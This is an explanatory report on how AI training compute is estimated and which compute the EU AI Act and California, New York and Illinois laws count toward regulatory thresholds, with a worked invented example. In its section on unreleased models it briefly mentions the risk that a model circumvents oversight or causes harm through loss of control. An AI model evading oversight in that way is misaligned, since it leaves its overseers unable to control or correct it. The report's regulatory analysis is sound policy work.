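# Compute spent outside the final training run and what it means for safety oversight

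## What a training-compute figure counts

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare the scale of training efforts, and lawmakers have tied duties to it. The EU AI Act, for instance, sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk. Whether a model crosses such a threshold depends on which operations are counted. The total usually leaves out many of a developer's operations, including those used for experiments, abandoned runs, generating training data with other models, and running the finished model for users.

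Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is a total and is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which would take one A100 about 200,000 weeks at top speed.

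### Two ways to estimate it

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model makes a prediction, and the training program then shifts the parameters a little to make the error smaller. The first way to estimate training compute needs only two facts about this process:

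**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

The 6 comes from counting the operations for one parameter as the model processes one token. In the forward pass, where the model turns its input into a prediction, the chip multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, requires two more multiplications of the same size for every block of parameters. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives this. One multiplication finds how the error responds to the parameters, and the other finds how it responds to the block's inputs, which is used in the calculation for the preceding block. Each takes 2 FLOP per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4 and the full training step 6. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language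 Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the same count. Running a finished model involves no backward pass, so it takes only 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text, the estimate is 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The second way starts from the hardware:

**training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation**

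Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves. Suppose the small model above trained on eight A100s for 33 hours (118,800 seconds) at 40% utilisation. Then 8 × 118,800 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 again gives about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Utilisation is the least certain of these factors. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, explains why chips run below peak speed: data arrives from memory more slowly than the chip can process it, chips sit idle until results arrive from other chips, and some jobs don't split evenly across thousands of processors. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%.

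The two methods give fairly similar results. For 23 models whose developers disclosed enough to apply both, Erben and colleagues report that the estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They also checked the first formula against a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B and found that its estimate was 6% too low. Most of what the formula leaves out is the compute used for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. This compute grows with the length of the text. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token, the formula should include only the active parameters.

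### From first idea to finished model

Few developers publish enough for outsiders to follow a model's whole development. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did publish enough for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the models were built, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the chip time.

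Developers begin with small models, because mistakes on them waste little compute. In a scaling experiment, researchers train a series of models of increasing size, fit a curve to the results and use it to plan the large one. Cai, Rutherford and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, to find the best balance between model size and amount of text for a given compute budget. The Olmo team also used small models to choose between candidate data sets. A small model may score no better than chance on a difficult test whatever its training data, so the team had to build a set of benchmarks that could detect differences at that scale.

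Researchers also run hyperparameter sweeps, in which they train the same model several times with different settings and keep the best result. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose and training doesn't change, such as the learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the parameters. Some runs fail because of software faults or sudden jumps in the error, and others produce a working model that the developer decides not to release. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, warns that published reports "only show what worked". Experiments, sweeps, failed runs and unreleased models make up research compute. Excluding data generation, research compute took about four-fifths of the chip-hours in Morrison and colleagues' count for Olmo 3.

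Meanwhile, other models may be producing synthetic data, which is training data that a model has written, selected or altered. This takes only forward passes, at 2 FLOP per token for each of the generating model's parameters. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million chip-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to generate examples for the later stages of training and to discard problems that their model already solved too often to learn from. Frontier's AMD chips are slower than the Nvidia H100s used for the training runs, so the chip-hours are not directly comparable.

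Pre-training is the long run in which the model learns to predict text. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics and code, and then on another 100 billion that included many long documents. Training on the 5.5 trillion tokens took 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the first formula. Ettinger and colleagues report that this part took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and 35 days on 1,024. At peak speed, those chips would have performed about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so the two methods agree if utilisation was 30%, counting time lost to crashes and restarts.

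Post-training is everything after pre-training. Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of good example answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of better and worse answers and usually needs an extra forward pass through a frozen copy of the model for comparison, which raises the compute from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model produces its own training material. It generates many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and a program scores each one, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running a piece of code. When a program can't score the attempts, developers use a reward model, a separate network trained to grade answers. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For Olmo 3, some chips generated rollouts while others updated the model. Rollouts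 averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the updating chips were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts to finish.

The size of this stage depends heavily on whether it is measured in chip-hours or FLOP, because generating text one token at a time leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. The post-training specific to the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, nearly all of it reinforcement learning, took 96,561 chip-hours, almost 9% of what its base model had needed. The updates covered 18.7 billion tokens, which is 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the first formula, and the rollouts add about a third if the generating chips produced no more tokens than the updates used. The total is less than half a percent of pre-training FLOP. Applying the hardware formula to this stage with the 30% utilisation of pre-training would overestimate its FLOP by a factor of about twenty.

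Many developers then make smaller versions by distillation, in which a student model trains to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher. Meta distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Producing such a student takes compute to train the teacher, to run the forward passes that generate the teacher's outputs, and to train the student itself.

Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model, whether to serve users or to produce training data. It comes to 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Using more of it can improve answers, as when a reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before it replies, or a search procedure has the model make many attempts and picks the best. One 10,000-token answer from a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so about 1.7 billion such answers would use as much compute as the pre-training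 of Olmo 3.

| Stage | FLOP per parameter per token | Normally in a published figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling experiments | 6, on small models | No |
| Hyperparameter sweeps | 6 | Only the run that led to the released model |
| Failed and abandoned runs | 6 | No |
| Synthetic data generation | 2, for the model that writes the data | Usually not |
| Pre-training | 6 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and preference tuning | 6 to 8 | Usually, sometimes as a separate number |
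| Reinforcement learning: rollouts | 2 | Depends on the method of estimation |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 6 | Usually |
| Reward models | 6 to train, 2 to score | No |
| Distillation | 6 for the student, 2 for the teacher's outputs | Student's training only |
| Search and long reasoning at use | 2 | No |

A published figure normally describes the final training run, meaning the pre-training and post-training that directly produced one model's weights (its finished parameter values). R&D compute is a wider total that covers research compute, data generation and final runs. The EU AI Act uses a separate measure, cumulative training compute, which includes compute used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before its release.

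Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of counting rules from an association of leading AI developers, follows the usual boundary and leaves out discarded branches because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. It also leaves out calculations that a chip repeats only to save memory, and it counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. In practice, what gets counted also depends on the method. A count of chip time includes rollouts and restarts after a crash, but an estimate that only multiplies parameters by the tokens used for updates does not.

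Many training-compute figures are also outsiders' estimates, because developers often disclose neither parameter counts nor chip time. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for a widely used database of models, grades each entry by its likely error. A "confident" entry should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, and a "speculative" one, such as the entry for OpenAI's GPT-4, within a factor of 31. An error as large as a factor of 31 can easily exceed the difference made by including or excluding fine-tuning.

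### Why regulators took up the measure

Training compute first appealed to regulators because of scaling laws, which are regularities in how models improve as they grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. When model size and data grew together, loss fell smoothly as compute rose, by about 11% for each tenfold increase, across many orders of magnitude. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability can bring greater risk. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these relationships is loose, which makes compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". They defend it as a first filter on practical grounds. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, from the planned size and data. A cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Cutting compute to stay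 below a threshold generally produces a weaker model, and since compute costs money, a high threshold spares small developers.

What to include in a training-compute figure seemed a minor question at first, because pre-training dominated the total. It made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to an article Epoch AI wrote jointly with policy staff at Google DeepMind. Heim and Koessler found in 2024 that fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. The thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so a few percent either way would rarely have changed a model's status. But these percentages cover only the final run and leave out research compute, which was already large. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026)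 estimate that the final runs of released models accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024.

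## Which compute the current laws count

The EU and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) place extra duties on a developer once the training compute of one of its models passes a fixed threshold. None of these laws counts all the compute that goes into building a model. The EU counts the final training run and some other compute, mainly what is used to generate private training data. The three states count the original training run and any later training of the same model, and their threshold is ten times the EU's.

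### The EU's cumulative count

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP.

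Under Recital 111, part of the Act's preamble, the "cumulative" total includes compute for activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. It therefore excludes compute used to answer customers' questions after release.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into working rules. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but they do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. An annex gives examples of what to count and what to leave out, and the Commission may change the list of exclusions as technology develops.

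Compute counts if it directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. This covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the update steps of reinforcement learning. The forward passes that generate non-public synthetic data also count, including those for samples the developer discards. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed all of them to find those 10.

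The compute used to train a model also counts toward any later model that reuses its parameters. If a developer trains two models separately with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and then averages their parameters, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold even though neither original model reached it.

The annex does not mention reinforcement learning rollouts, but they almost certainly count. They contribute to the model's capabilities, and they closely resemble private synthetic data, since a model writes text that is then used for training.

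Developers may leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. They may also leave out calculations that a chip repeats to save memory, as well as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which only diagnose the model.

A larger exclusion is that developers don't have to count the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, a reward model, or a value function (a network that predicts how well an attempt will score). They do have to count the compute the teacher uses to write private training data.

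The most important exclusion for research compute covers work that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". The Commission's examples are exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data. Hyperparameter sweeps also fit this description. For example, a developer might train a small model with five different learning rates, use the best rate for the large run and delete all five models. The compute for those five models doesn't count, because only the knowledge of which rate worked carries over. If the developer instead starts the final run from the parameters of an earlier trial, the compute for that trial counts.

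Some cases are harder to classify. A developer that discards 90% of a batch of synthetic data must count the compute for the whole batch, but one that judges the entire experiment a failure and discards everything counts none. The Commission gives no example of an experiment that an AI agent designs and interprets. On a literal reading, that compute would count if it improved the model, because humans would not have learnt the lessons from the experiment. Experts working for the Commission's Joint Research Centre have proposed a different counting rule.

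The Commission also uses a lower threshold. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. For models without systemic risk, "training compute" means only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Compute used to generate private synthetic data therefore counts only toward the higher threshold, for systemic risk.

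### When developers must estimate, and how accurately

Developers should make their first estimate before the large pre-training run begins, because by then they have planned the run and allocated the chips. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵, they must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. If it is lower, they should keep tracking their compute, since later stages may still push the total over the threshold.

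The European Commission regards everything a developer does to a model after pre-training starts as development of the same model, even after release. Renaming an updated version does not reset the compute count. When a different company modifies the model, the Commission holds that company responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

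Developers may estimate compute from chip time or from the model's design, using the two formulas described earlier. They must count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. In the developer's best judgement, the estimate should be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and the developer should document its assumptions. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training is complete.

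Crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the developer can contest. In its notification, the developer can use evidence such as benchmark results or forecasts to argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold, but it will not exempt a model because of its safety measures. It can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if it judges that the model's capabilities or impact match those of the leading models.

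The Commission has been able to enforce these rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The threshold has been under review for more than a year. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In July 2025 it was preparing to brief member states on a possible update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). An internal note listed a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed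 to an update, despite calls from experts and governments.

The counting rules also seem to have stayed the same. In May 2026, the Commission's official page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still offered the version of 18 July 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but the changes highlighted in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amending regulation, don't alter the compute count. They are later dates for high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and new enforcement powers for the Commission's AI Office.

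### The three US state laws

The figure of 10²⁶ operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025. The order required developers of models above that level to report to the federal government. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that the state threshold mirrors the one in the order.

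California acted first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The total must include the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Compute from successive updates therefore accumulates toward the threshold, much as it does in the EU.

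On a plain reading, rollouts count because they are part of the computing for reinforcement learning. The definition does not mention synthetic data, teacher models, reward models or experiments. A lawyer could argue that "shall include" introduces a partial list and that generating training data is part of training. The narrower reading, that these don't count, is more natural because everything on the list is training or modification of the model itself. Reward models are the hardest case, because training one is arguably part of the computing for reinforcement learning. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition.

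SB 53 applies to a developer that has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a frontier model, so it can apply from the start of training. A company that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model appears to fall outside the law, because it has not used that much compute itself.

New York at first chose a different test. The original version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), it also covered distilled models if the developer used a frontier model or its output to train a smaller model of similar capability and spent over $5 million on compute to do so. A distilled model could therefore be covered even if its own training used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

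The legislature then removed the cost test and the distillation provision, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model in almost the same words as California's law. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

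Illinois followed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. The act's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

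### Revenue tests and models kept inside the company

All three states combine the compute threshold with a revenue test. Any company that trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer". It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most duties apply only to large developers.

A frontier developer of any size must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, including details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. California allows 15 days for this and New York allows 72 hours. All three states require a warning within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

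A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York and Illinois also require a large developer to file a disclosure statement with its ownership and contact details before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Under the Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the requirements for the safety framework and the yearly audits both start in January 2028.

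Smaller frontier developers face weaker enforcement under New York's act and the Illinois Senate's text, where the civil penalties for reporting failures apply only to large developers. Those penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The EU has no revenue test for its systemic-risk duties, and revenue matters there mainly because the maximum fine depends on turnover.

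The state laws also cover models that a company never releases, because they define a frontier model by how much compute trained it. A large developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. But the release report is due only when the developer makes a model available to others.

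In the EU, the status of an internal model is less clear. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But under the Commission's published answers to common questions, internal use can count as reaching the market if it is essential to providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026) warns companies in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. An unreleased model that a chatbot company uses to run its customer service might well be covered, while one used only for experiments probably would not be.

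| Duty | Depends on revenue? | Reaches unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | No | Only if internal use counts as placing the model on the market |
| States: basic report at release | No | No |
| States: critical incident reports | No | Yes |
| States: published safety framework | Yes | Yes |
| States: summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Yes | Yes |
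| New York and Illinois: disclosure statement | Yes | Yes |
| Illinois: yearly independent audit | Yes | Yes, through the framework |

### One model under both rules

An invented model shows how the two counts differ. It has 100 billion parameters, and its developer pre-trains it on 10 trillion tokens. A teacher model with 1 trillion parameters wrote 1 trillion of those tokens, which the developer keeps private. During reinforcement learning the model generates 3 trillion tokens and trains on each of them once. The rules of 6 FLOP per parameter per token for training and 2 for generation give these totals:

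- Pre-training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Writing the synthetic data: 2 × 10¹² × 10¹² = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Reinforcement learning: (2 + 6) × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹²) = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The developer also used 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train a reward model, 4 × 10²⁵ to train the teacher, and 3 × 10²⁵ on experiments and failed runs.

| Component | FLOP | In the EU count? | In the state count? |
|---|---|---|---|
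| Pre-training | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| Private synthetic data | 2 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model training | 5 × 10²³ | No | Probably not |
| Teacher training | 4 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| Experiments and failed runs | 3 × 10²⁵ | No | No |
| **Total** | **8.1 × 10²⁵** | **1.04 × 10²⁵** | **8.4 × 10²⁴** |
| Threshold | | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |

The compute counted under EU law is 4% above the threshold, so the law presumes that the model has systemic risk. But that is only about 13% of the compute used to develop the model. Most of the rest went to the teacher model and the experiments.

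Small changes would bring the model back under the EU threshold. If the synthetic data were public, the total would fall to 8.4 × 10²⁴, with no change to the model or its training. Leaving out the rollouts, which the annex does not mention, would cut the total by 6 × 10²³, to 9.8 × 10²⁴.

The date of the estimate matters too. Suppose that before pre-training the developer planned only 1 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning. Its estimate would have been 8.8 × 10²⁴, so it would not have needed to notify. The total would then have crossed 10²⁵ during reinforcement learning, after 2.5 trillion tokens. The duty to notify would have begun once the developer knew that the total would cross 10²⁵.

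The permitted error is larger than any of these differences. If the true total is 1.04 × 10²⁵, a reported figure anywhere from 8.0 × 10²⁴ to 1.5 × 10²⁵ is within the 30% margin. A developer whose best estimate was 8.0 × 10²⁴ would conclude in good faith that it did not need to notify. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. The private synthetic data makes up 19% of this model's EU count, so an acceptable error could be as large as that whole share. The developer must use its best judgement and record its assumptions, so it may not pick the most convenient figure in the range.

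The teacher model's own training took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the EU threshold, so selling access to it in the EU would bring it under the systemic-risk rules. If the developer uses it only to write training data, its status depends on whether writing that data is essential to providing a product. The Commission has not settled this point in its published answers.

The compute that the three states' laws count for this model is about a twelfth of the threshold. Adding the reward model, the teacher and every experiment would still leave the total below 10²⁶ FLOP, so the model would create no duties there even for a company with billions in revenue. The height of the threshold therefore matters more in this case than which compute counts. Which compute counts would start to matter for a project about twelve times as large in every component. The state laws would then count about 10²⁶ FLOP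 and leave out 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of synthetic data generation and more than 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of teacher training and experiments.

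## The case for measuring only the final run

The laws leave out most of the compute behind a model, and some researchers think this is right. The fullest case is in two works, one by Lennart Heim and Koessler and the other by Erben and colleagues, including Heim. These researchers think a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and that measuring the compute that directly shaped a model's weights is enough for that.

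### A first filter

Heim and Koessler compare the threshold with rules in other fields that use an easily measured number to decide what to examine. The US Environmental Protection Agency starts an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and does a thorough assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. The user count is a workable way to choose which platforms to examine, even though a platform doesn't suddenly become dangerous at 45 million users.

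Because compute is a crude measure, they want it to trigger mainly cheap or reversible duties, such as notifying the regulator, testing the model and securing its weights during testing. The test results should determine which costlier safeguards the developer needs. If the model proves harmless, the developer should be able to drop the precautions. They think the EU AI Act largely fits this scheme, since a developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk.

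*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, takes the same position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is more guarded, concluding that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as a cheap initial screen and shouldn't be used alone.

The practical advantages that Heim and Koessler claim for compute hold up to different degrees.

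Developers can estimate compute before training, so a regulator can ask for security measures before the weights exist. Tests can't be run until there is a model. This is a good argument for using compute, but a weaker one for counting only the final run. Many of the experiments behind a model finish before its large run begins, so a developer could report their compute along with the estimate for that run.

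Training compute is hard to reduce without losing capability. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, because a developer can train a model to do badly on one test and lose little else. Better methods do reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler regard that as ordinary progress, which regulators can follow by moving the threshold. A developer might also try to stay below the threshold by training a smaller model and using more compute to run it. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget.

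Compute could be easy to check, because cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing and could report them to a regulator. So far this is only a possibility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the existing rules it examines rely on what developers report, with no independent technical means of verification. Counting only the final run also makes checking harder, because chip-hours cover everything a customer ran and somebody has to separate the final run from the experiments.

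A threshold on the final run's compute has the advantage of falling only on developers rich enough to pay for large runs. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, and for 10²⁵ about $7 million. Many companies can already afford the lower figure, and the amount of AI compute that a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A fixed threshold will gradually reach smaller firms, so the advantage lasts only if regulators keep raising the threshold.

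### Which operations belong to the model

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They saw no evidence for basing duties on a wider total, because scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute. Fine-tuning also used little compute, and since developers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, including it would require a new count for every version. They accept that post-training can improve a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. To allow for this, they would add a safety buffer by setting the threshold perhaps ten times lower than the capabilities of current models would suggest.

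The claim that post-training is small soon became out of date. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on post-training. They include post-training in their count, and decide on each technique by asking two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the parameters of the final model?
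2. Does it produce training inputs that depend on the current state of that model?

If the answer to either is yes, the compute counts. Otherwise it doesn't.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained by having it play Go against itself, shows why Erben and colleagues ask about the model's current state. Before each move, the program searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training on that move took only about 10¹¹. Counting only the training updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because the resulting positions suited the program as it was at that moment and would have been much less useful for training a different one. The same reasoning applies to the rollouts that a language model generates during reinforcement learning.

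Their test counts only part of the compute used for preference tuning. When the Allen Institute for AI tuned Tülu 405B, other models wrote some of the candidate answers and a strong model graded them. The test excludes the compute that produced those graded answers, because they could help train any model. The tuning method also needed the probabilities that a frozen copy of the model assigned to each answer. These are useless for training another model, so the test includes the compute used to calculate them. The tuning and the frozen copy's work together took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to train the underlying model.

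Reusable synthetic data therefore falls outside the count, along with failed experiments and the training of most teacher and reward models. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that Recital 111 of the AI Act suggests counting synthetic data, and the Commission chose to count it when it is private. That choice puts the invented model in the previous section over the EU threshold.

Erben and colleagues add a 20% significance rule to spare developers from tracking every minor operation. A developer may leave out techniques that together use less than 20% of total training compute, and only has to certify that they fall below this limit. The regulator can still demand a count for any technique that raises particular concerns. Erben and colleagues chose 20% because they expected an error of about 18% after averaging two independent estimates of a run, and rounded up. They consider an omission of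 this size harmless because frontier thresholds are a factor of ten apart. The Frontier Model Forum is stricter and accepts approximations only if they change the total by less than 5%.

The 20% does matter close to a threshold. A developer that tracks 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP but omits just under a fifth of the total may have used 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, crossing the EU's 10²⁵ threshold without reporting it.

### One experiment, many models

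Erben and colleagues recommend ignoring discarded branches, the experimental versions of a model that a developer abandons. They concede that these use significant compute, but see them as contributing to "the general advancement of the field". Every new model builds on earlier published work, and nobody adds the compute behind that work to the new model's total. They think a developer's own abandoned experiments should be treated the same way.

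One practical reason to measure only the final run is that a single experiment can inform many later models, and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. If a developer uses 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on experiments and then trains three models with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, it is unclear how much of the experimental compute to count toward each model.

| How to charge the experiments | Total for each model (FLOP) | Difficulty |
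|---|---|---|
| All to every model | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | The same experiments count three times |
| All to the first model released | 3.5 × 10²⁵ for one, 5 × 10²⁴ for the others | The order of release decides which model the law covers |
| An equal share to each | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | The total depends on how many models the developer releases |

With equal shares, the developer could release six such models instead of three, and each would come to exactly 10²⁵, which does not exceed the EU threshold. The developer also has to make its estimate before pre-training, when it may not know how many later models will use the results.

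Research compute is also hard to attribute across companies. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each one. A law that traced all research to models would need a rule for dividing that compute among Meta, DeepSeek and everyone else who used the same methods.

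Erben and colleagues describe a similar obstacle for teacher models, which help to train other models. They write that even with complete records, nobody can reliably say how much of a teacher's training compute contributed to better data for the student. UltraFeedback, a public collection of graded answers, drew on 17 models, many of them closed models whose developers have not disclosed their compute.

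However, counting the same compute several times is not always a mistake. The EU already counts a base model's compute toward every version built on it, which is right because each version has the abilities that compute produced. The double counting would matter only if someone added the models' totals together. It is harder to tell how much a given experiment improved a given model, because the model does not contain the experiment in the way it contains its base model's parameters. This is a problem only if a law assigns compute to individual models. A total for everything a company ran in a year would not require dividing the compute among them.

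### When the research stays private

The comparison with published work is only partly sound. A published method lets everyone get more capability from the same compute, and regulators can respond by lowering the threshold for everyone. A private finding helps only one developer. If it halves the compute needed for a given capability, that developer can build with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP what a rival needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match. Only the rival then crosses the EU threshold, even though the two models are equally capable.

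Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* to exempt resources that were already open to everyone but count a project's own research, even though they admit that no research happens in isolation. The Commission makes a similar distinction for synthetic data but not for experiments.

Epoch AI notes that companies behind the frontier learn what works from publications, rumours and the outputs of leading models. But private findings leak out slowly this way, and only in part. In the meantime, the leading developer keeps its advantage, and its models are the most important for the filter to catch.

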